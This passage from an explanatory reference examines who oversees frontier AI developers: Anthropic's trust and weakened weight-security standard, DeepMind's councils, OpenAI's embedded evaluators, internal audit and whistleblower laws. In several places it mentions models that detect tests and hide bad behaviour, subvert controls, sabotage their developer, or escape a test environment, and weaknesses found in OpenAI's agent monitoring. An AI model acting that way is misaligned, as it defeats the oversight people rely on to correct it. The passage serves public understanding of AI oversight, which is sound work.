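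The founders also have influence beyond their votes. Daniela Amodei, the president and Dario's sister, chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee, which the stock exchange would normally require to be independent. Anthropic is exempt from that rule because the trust controls the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trustees look better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

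Anthropic's officer has usually been one of these founders. Jared Kaplan took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. The prospectus listed about 242 million shares for Kaplan, including some options. At the $99 price that HuffPost Greece reported on 30 November, they would be worth about $24 billion. If Kaplan still holds the post, he is hard to intimidate but has a very large stake in the company's success. Amodei has written that the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That pledge reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

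*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor, who had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly settles who decides, by naming the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the policy is voluntary, and the board can amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so an investor or regulator could not treat it as a clause in the company's charter.

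According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of the model's public release. This is the clearest case of someone else stopping an Anthropic model. None of the company's own bodies had held the model back.

### The security standard before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed its requirements for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. The requirements were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections that Anthropic first applied eight days after the change, when it launched Claude Opus 4.

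The old standard covered theft by employees, except by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In its public log, Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He pointed out that the company's definition of a sophisticated insider included anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that processed the weights. On that reading, the exception covered many of the people best placed to steal the weights.

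Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. For chemical and biological weapons, its main worry was that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards for any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model's weights. It said that so few employees could steal the weights that those employees added little to the risk. The other danger that called for ASL-3 was an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which did not depend on theft.

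The last point is sound, but the others are weaker. One thief could publish the weights, and then large numbers of people would have an unguarded model that Anthropic could never recall, whereas it can usually repair a jailbreak. A small number of possible thieves is not necessarily a small risk either. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 employees could take the weights and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

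1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Anthropic could reply that one in 1,000 is far too high for carefully vetted staff, or that its limits on outgoing data would stop most of them whatever the standard required.

Even if Anthropic had good reasons for the change, it was a correction only if the company could have met the old wording on 22 May. In that case the public lost little and the timing was just clumsy. Otherwise, Anthropic lowered a requirement to fit a launch, even if the lower requirement was more sensible. The company has not published enough to tell. The old wording had stood since October 2024 and survived another revision in March 2025, so it is less likely that Anthropic noticed a drafting error by chance the week before it mattered. Anthropic could instead have kept the standard, admitted that it did not yet meet it, and relied on the policy's provision for interim measures.

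Anthropic did publish the change before the launch, whereas OpenAI explained its disputed reading of its own framework only in the launch document for GPT-5.3-Codex. Changes to Anthropic's policy also need the board's approval, so neither the officer nor Amodei could make the change alone. But that approval is limited protection if directors are told they are approving a minor edit to a footnote. JPMorgan also had a respectable case for replacing its risk model, and it did so just as the old model became inconvenient.

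There was a precedent at Anthropic. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The argument was reasonable and publishing the lapse was unusually candid, but Anthropic had still responded to a missed requirement by loosening it.

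By contrast, Anthropic then applied the stronger ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold for ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. The protections included filters that block dangerous questions about weapons and sometimes block harmless ones, which was a drawback for customers. Anthropic put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe enough for weaker safeguards, whereas NASA's managers had put it on the people who wanted to wait.

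A company that only wanted an easy launch could have declared Opus 4 below the threshold, and outsiders would have struggled to contradict it. Applying ASL-3 as a precaution therefore counts against the most cynical explanation of the footnote. But a sceptic could argue that Anthropic was able to apply ASL-3 early only because it had just made the standard easier to meet. Both may be true, as the officials who took an uncertain finding seriously also had some control over how burdensome it would be to act on it.

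### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and has no trust or separate shareholders. The directors who could overrule its executives sit on Alphabet's board, which also oversees search, advertising and driverless cars. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

Two internal councils review Google DeepMind's models. The Responsibility and Safety Council examines research and products against Google's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council looks at extreme risks from very capable future systems. According to the company, Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president, have chaired the first, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led the second. All three are executives or senior scientists at Google DeepMind.

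Google DeepMind's technical reports on the Gemini models describe a useful safeguard at a lower level. A group outside the development team runs some of the safety tests and reports the results to inform release decisions. The developers learn the broad findings but not the exact questions, so they cannot train a model just to pass the tests. This protects the evidence better than the arrangement in the invented example, where the team lead could retitle the study, but it does not determine who acts on the results.

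Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes the process in more detail than the people who carry it out. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) summarises the process as a sequence that starts with early-warning tests. Staff assess the risk a model would pose without protections, add safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. Someone then decides whether to accept that risk. For models that reach a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold, staff also write a safety case.

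A launch depends on the acceptance step. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that "appropriate" corporate governance bodies would approve the response when a model set off a warning. It gave the two councils and a compliance council at Google as examples. It did not say which of them would handle a given model, so a tester with an unwelcome finding could not tell from the framework whom to persuade. It also did not say whether one body could overrule another, or what would happen if Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, disagreed.

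The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index makes a similar criticism, concluding that it "remains unclear" which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. It recommends clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. The councils' membership suggests that the problem goes beyond disclosure, because even if the Responsibility and Safety Council has a veto, executives would be the ones exercising it.

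### What the AI Safety Index can see

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the summer edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using published documents, test results and a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, each deciding how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

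Anthropic came first in the index with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The index assesses risk governance under "Safety Frameworks", where Anthropic earned a B− and Google DeepMind a C. Google DeepMind also received a C− for "Governance and Accountability", but three of that area's four indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's structure and purpose, so the grade is not a verdict on its councils.

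The graders could not read minutes or interview the councils, so it was hard to tell whether a company had few arrangements in place or had just not disclosed them. The survey answers are the companies' own accounts. Google DeepMind may have a clear rule that it has never published. The index supports the claim that outsiders cannot identify an independent body with the power to halt a deployment, but it can't show that none exists.

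The institute and some of its graders also have positions of their own. One indicator, in a different area, records whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, whose staff helped to write the critical review of OpenAI's restructuring. Anyone can still check the finding about Google DeepMind against the published framework. But the letter grades involve more judgement, and because individual grades are confidential, readers cannot see how much the seven disagreed.

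## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

The AI Safety Index's graders often couldn't tell whether a company lacked a rule or just hadn't published it. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access to a company's internal models, systems and staff, might be able to. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to admit such evaluators and pledged that Anthropic would give them the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

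OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November. Two of the assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, have explained their terms in some detail. Their statements are good evidence of what they are allowed to see and publish, but it is too early to know how OpenAI will treat an unwelcome result.

### Why evaluators want to work on site

Outside testers have usually received a finished or nearly finished model and put questions to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* (November 2025) defended outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation", the risk that a company's own staff find what they expect.

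Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a weakness in testing a model only by questioning it, which is that newer models can increasingly tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently in each. A model that hid its bad behaviour during tests would pass, however many tests of the same kind evaluators ran. Evaluators therefore want to see how the company trained the model, how the model behaves in daily use inside the company, and the reasoning it writes out before answering, called its chain of thought.

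An assessor on site can also check how the company handled its own results. In the invented example at the start of this reference, an outsider with access only to the model might rediscover the 18% failure rate. An assessor who could read the drafts would also see that the team lead had cut two techniques and that the head of safety had pooled the tests.

OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they worked under escort, on devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI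 said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

A separate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gave three outside researchers a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had wide access but too little time to read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised Anthropic's change to its security standard, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

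### Four assessors and their tasks

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, its outputs and monitoring records | It covers one training run |
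| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, the largest such team whose size is public. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions the team will examine: whether training encourages a model to subvert the controls on it, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the model, and whether anyone could detect it in the model's reasoning. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies, which gives it useful knowledge of the models but also makes it less of an outsider.

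METR will set its own priorities in its assessment of OpenAI, but only within a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR had wanted to do more. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training might suppress the evidence of worse faults. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than this proposal. The two have only provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

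Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the job closest to auditing an assurance function, because it will judge OpenAI's tests as well as its models. Its first visit lasts six weeks from early December. A second visit of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform decisions to release models. That visit could cover the kind of editing and delay described throughout this reference, but Transluce and OpenAI have not settled its details.

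### Access and interviews

Apollo can study code, data and the results of training runs, and can question versions of a model saved partway through training. Its access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

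That promise is valuable but hard to enforce. Almost anything inside an AI company touches on security or intellectual property, so a manager who wants to withhold an embarrassing log can usually cite one of those as the reason. Transluce can ask for more access during its visit, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. To address this, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

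OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people worked on a model and four of them know about a dropped test result. An assessor who interviewed ten of the 50 at random would meet at least one of the four with probability

1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 60%

If the company picks the ten interviewees, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%, and the assessor can't tell what it is. Even without intending to hide anything, the company may offer senior people who explain things well but are less likely to have run the test themselves. The right to suggest names helps, because interviewees often mention someone else the assessor should see, but only if OpenAI usually agrees to the suggestions.

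Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents an assessor from publishing rumors as fact. But a tester who told Apollo about the 18% in the invented example would also have to help it find the test log.

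### Disputes and the route to the directors

Transluce takes a disagreement over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, and if that fails, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

This may be the most valuable clause in the pilot. The committee has had to rely heavily on management for information, and a Transluce report would give the directors evidence unedited by OpenAI executives. The clause doesn't give Transluce stop authority, and the directors could still choose not to act. But if a release later caused harm of a kind the report described, they could not easily claim that they hadn't been told.

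### Money, jobs and the next invitation

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and supplies the devices and workspace. METR also refuses payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In this respect, both are more independent than Andersen was at Enron. Some experimental evidence suggests that it matters who pays an auditor.

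They still depend on OpenAI for access. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 and OpenAI can refuse, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to avoid offending the company. METR has been open about such pressures. In an earlier assessment, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it acknowledged setting a relatively high bar for disputing redactions and sometimes leaving out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good editing, but it also lets a tester soften a finding without being asked to.

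Goodfire's position is the least clear. It studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of its results. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. An assessor may be excellent at finding faults in training even if the company it assesses recently tried to buy it, but it is a poor choice to tell the public how serious those faults are.

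OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Anthropic is stricter about the outside reviewers of its risk reports, whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods, the gaps that people must leave between jobs. AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and a cooling-off period before joining a competitor protects against that. Requiring one before an assessor joins OpenAI would protect the assessment, since an assessor who hopes for a job there has a reason to be agreeable. American financial audit has a similar rule to protect audits, which bars a firm from auditing a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit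 for the firm within the previous year.

### What the public will learn

Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo calls this right to describe the conditions and limits of its own work "meta-transparency". It is a clear improvement on the July and August exercise, when METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had removed.

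Transluce also controls the text of its report, apart from redactions of confidential material, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This exception is large, because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing and a company may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, the finding would reach the directors but not the public.

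OpenAI also wants time to repair faults before anyone publishes them. This is one of seven principles for outside assessors that the company set out on 22 September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often accept a similar delay, since publishing how to bypass a safeguard would help attackers. But in the invented example, the repair comes after the launch, so customers would use the model for weeks without knowing about the weakness. An assessor could reduce this problem by publishing the failure rate at once and the technique later.

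### How far the pilot is from "employee-level" access

According to ITPro, OpenAI says assessors will get some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In October, METR had said that for experiments on unreleased models it would ideally want the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have.

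The sharpest criticism, from Mowshowitz, is that assessors have no access to Slack, the messaging service where much of a company's daily discussion takes place. Messages can show who asked for a finding to be reworded, while formal documents usually record only the final wording. Much of what is known about Carl Bass's removal from Enron's affairs and about the missing photographs of Columbia comes from internal e-mails and notes. An assessor who reads only a Capabilities Report may learn less about how it was written than investigators later learned about those two cases.

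Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although he welcomes the pilot as a start. Mother Jones argues that in an independent investigation, OpenAI would not decide so much of what the assessors investigate or offer each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but anyone can check its main points against the assessors' own statements.

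OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about Hugging Face. All three regard the pilot as a retreat from Altman's promise. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's ostensible reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had shared information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had asked colleagues why auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them much more, and that nobody had a good answer. All three have a grievance against the company, but they also saw some of the negotiations or the earlier inquiry from inside. Employees who meet the new assessors will know about the dismissals, and some will probably say less as a result, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

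OpenAI says in its announcement that its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that norms for such assessments "have yet to be standardized". It describes the agreements as a first phase and says they support its commitments under September's White House accord. All of this is reasonable for a pilot, and a company whose agents have just escaped from a test environment has good reason to be careful about who can copy its code. But the need for secrecy explains the supervised devices better than it explains the narrow scope of METR's work, because someone who can safely study one training run on site could presumably study the records of an incident there too.

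### AI Assurance Levels and a common standard

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for comparing such arrangements, based on how much confidence an outsider can place in an audit. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, roughly what the best outside testing had already achieved. At Levels 2 and 3, the auditors see more of the company and take less of what it tells them on trust. Level 4 is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, and so would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

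OpenAI's pilot looks like Level 1 with some features of Level 2. The assessors have access to unreleased models, internal documents and staff, well beyond what they would need to test a finished product. Apollo's four months and Transluce's route to the directors are also more than a basic audit requires. But each assessment covers a few systems for a limited time, nobody examines how the company as a whole makes safety decisions, and OpenAI controls too much of the evidence for the results to be reliable if it deliberately deceived the assessors. Employee-level access would move the pilot up the scale, but only if the assessors also had the time and remit to use it.

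Common terms would make it harder for a company to give one assessor worse conditions than another. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions that evaluators should work under, and Transluce will use it to document its own working conditions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If they fund it and choose its directors, they will have some control over the standards that assessors apply to them.

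Before Enron's collapse, the American accounting profession financed its own Public Oversight Board. In 2000 the accountants' association refused to pay for a review, requested by the SEC, of whether the large firms were following the rules on independence. The regulator that replaced the board in 2002 is funded by compulsory fees, and the SEC appoints its members. AI companies could copy much of the newer arrangement without a law by committing money to an oversight body several years ahead and letting outsiders choose its directors.

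### Boeing's engineers and the regulator's work

Boeing has long employed people with the access that AI assessors want. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator, lacks the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets approved manufacturers do much of this work themselves under an Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, these engineers decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. They know the aircraft and the people who built it, and they can withhold approval, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers.

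Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, quoted a November 2016 Boeing survey of the engineers who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The figures don't show how often anyone gave in to the pressure, and people who had felt it may have been more likely to reply.

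The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the outcome as catastrophic. The FAA's guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

Congress reformed the scheme in 2020 and ordered a review by an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of these engineers, which left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. Senior managers' beliefs about Boeing's safety culture also differed from what other employees told the panel, and some employees doubted that the company's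 reporting systems would protect them.

Unlike Boeing with its engineers, OpenAI can't cut its outside assessors' salaries or make them redundant, but it can decide what they see, whom they meet and whether they come back. Boeing's engineers had enough access to learn about the simulator test, but that didn't help the FAA. An AI company that grants assessors employee-level access could avoid Boeing's mistake by leaving decisions about their pay, appointment and return visits to someone other than the managers whose models they examine.

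## Internal audit, whistleblower channels and the laws that require them

OpenAI's outside assessors leave after a few weeks or months, and the company can decline to invite them back, while its employees stay and many already know what an assessor would have to ask for. A company can use that knowledge by hiring auditors who report to the board, or by giving employees a protected way to report a danger. Legislators and regulators have begun to write rules for both, but most of these rules specify who must receive a finding and not what that person must do with it.

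### The case for an internal audit function

Schuett argues for internal audit on the grounds that outside directors work part-time and rely on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and a chief audit executive, who leads the third line in the three lines model, would tell it how far to trust that estimate. In the invented example at the start of this reference, the head of safety calculates a failure rate of 2.7% by pooling two different tests, and an auditor could warn the directors that this was a poor method.

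Schuett lists several ways a company's tests can mislead it. Staff may never test for a particular capability, or their results may not predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. The people who built the model may also run the tests and play down bad results. Auditors could check how staff choose their tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and challenge generous interpretations. They could also find out whether the company follows its safety framework in practice. Staff have a strong incentive to conclude that safeguards are adequate, because the alternative may be an expensive pause.

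Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could receive whistleblower complaints. The auditors don't answer to the manager the complaint concerns, and they can take it to the board. They also work inside the company, so an employee could show them dangerous technical details without leaking anything. Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors don't typically do this.

He acknowledges the drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of it. Repeating that work could have taken weeks or months more, though he believes this would have been good for the public and perhaps for OpenAI. Few people know both auditing and AI, and an auditor who doesn't understand a test has to rely on the tester's explanation.

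The most serious drawback is capture. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent, and Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle for every internal audit function. He recommends also using outside auditors and testers, but that helps only if the same managers don't choose the outsiders and decide what they see.

### How it might work in practice

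Gomez and colleagues turn the proposal into practical choices. Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date as people discover new jailbreaks. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer. They cover release decisions, escalation routes and executives' power to override advice, where many of the failures described so far took place.

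Auditing only decisions can give false assurance. Equifax, an American credit bureau, had documented its risks and incident procedures, but in 2017 attackers exploited a known software flaw that it had not fixed.

The paper favours staffing internal audit with a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The specialists add expertise and credibility, and the chief auditor can restrict the most sensitive material to a few people. A fully outsourced team is quicker to set up. Monzo, a British online bank, used one in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. But an outside firm that also sells consulting has the same conflict of interest that Andersen had at Enron. Auditors who come from the safety team have a different conflict, and need a cooling-off period before they check controls they helped to design.

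Timing is a bigger problem. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, while major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three launches could pass between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits after an incident, and rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. Even a rapid review would come too late in the invented example, where the finding and the launch are three weeks apart. Internal auditors could tell the directors that the company habitually pools awkward results, but seldom in time to affect the launch.

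Auditors also need the right evidence. Organisation charts and minutes show who is supposed to decide, and written procedures show how a test should run. Interviews and incident records show what people did, and technical logs show how the model behaved. Without interviews and logs, auditors can judge only whether a procedure is well designed, not whether anyone follows it. A company can protect its secrets by making auditors work in a secure room, limiting their time or monitoring their sessions. If it still withholds evidence, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain why.

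### Whether any developer has one

Schuett found no sign of an internal audit function at any frontier developer in 2024, though he relied on public information, and companies may have structures they don't publicise. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole or their compliance with their own frameworks. There is still no publicly known internal audit function that covers frontier safety.

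Alphabet and Meta, like most large listed companies, have ordinary internal auditors, and Anthropic will probably need them now that it has sold shares to the public. But these auditors deal mostly with accounts, security and legal compliance. WorldCom's internal auditors had a reporting line to the audit committee and still left the financial statements to Andersen for years. An AI developer's auditors could likewise leave the capability tests to the safety team.

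Anthropic has come closest to doing the work of internal audit without the formal structure. It has an internal team whose job is to show how the company's safety methods could fail. This team and METR both reviewed Anthropic's analysis for a 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company. This criticism is useful, but the team would be a third line only if the directors appointed its head and received its reports.

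### OpenAI's exit agreements

An internal auditor would give employees one more person to report concerns to. Until May 2024, OpenAI employees risked losing money if they criticised the company after they left. That month Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his stake at nearly $2 million.

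Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise.

A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. An employee who saw only a 10% chance of losing $2 million would face an expected cost of $200,000 for speaking out, while nearly all the benefit would go to other people. The agreements didn't stop anyone from complaining internally, but people often leave because internal complaints have failed, and those who signed could not say so publicly.

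On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories objected to broad confidentiality terms that kept staff from speaking openly about risks. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

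The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for employees who publish confidential information after other routes have failed. Companies can reasonably object to that last request, because an employee who misjudges a risk could publish details that help an attacker. The signatories partly met this objection by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous route if they have one.

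### Where the new rules send a finding

| Rule | Legal force | Who receives the finding | Must anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | The company's internal channel, then its officers and directors each quarter | The company must report its progress to the employee; directors need not act |
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law | The board or an equivalent body | The company must add safeguards if it judges the risk unacceptable |
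| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | State officials; the public gets a summary | The attorney general can enforce the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | State officials, after an incident | The state can penalise a company that fails to report |
| White House accord | None | An outside auditor and a board committee | No |

### California's SB 53

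*California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025) requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, so an executive in charge of a launch can't keep a complaint from the board indefinitely. The developer doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses.

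A quarter is still a long time before a launch. In the invented example, the tester has 21 days between the finding and the release. If the tester complained at once, and the quarterly report was equally likely to fall on any of the quarter's 91 days, the chance that the directors would see the complaint before the launch is

21 / 91 ≈ 23%

A company can tell its directors sooner, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

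The law protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments removed protection for contractors. The law would therefore probably not protect an outside assessor working at OpenAI or a product engineer who came across a danger by accident. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

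The danger must also amount to a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must cause that harm in one of a few specified ways, such as giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The tester in the example found that the model helps a human attacker, which seems to fit neither description.

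The tester would have a better argument under a second ground, which protects reports that the company has broken SB 53. The law requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so pooling the tests to get below the threshold could be a breach. The head of safety would reply that 2.7% was a reasonable reading of "reliably", so the tester's protection may depend on the same disputed word as the launch.

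SB 53 helps employees most when they have to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under SB 53, an employee need only show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the executive's concerns, as described, were not about a catastrophic risk, so she might not have benefited from these rules.

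Covered employees can also report to California's attorney general or a federal authority, and no contract may prevent this. But SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, and it doesn't specifically ban agreements never to criticise the company in public. SB 53 therefore meets the open letter's request for an anonymous reporting route better than the letter's request for a right to warn the public.

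The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it. Late amendments lowered that maximum from $10 million, according to the legislative analysis. The penalties do not cover the internal reporting channel, so an employee whose complaints went unanswered would probably have to sue.

SB 53 also creates a route for findings about models that the public never sees. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the law doesn't require it to respond to them. If Transluce's unpublished findings about an internal OpenAI model were used in such an assessment, the office could learn of them.

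### The European code

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show compliance in other ways, and from 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand information or recall a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

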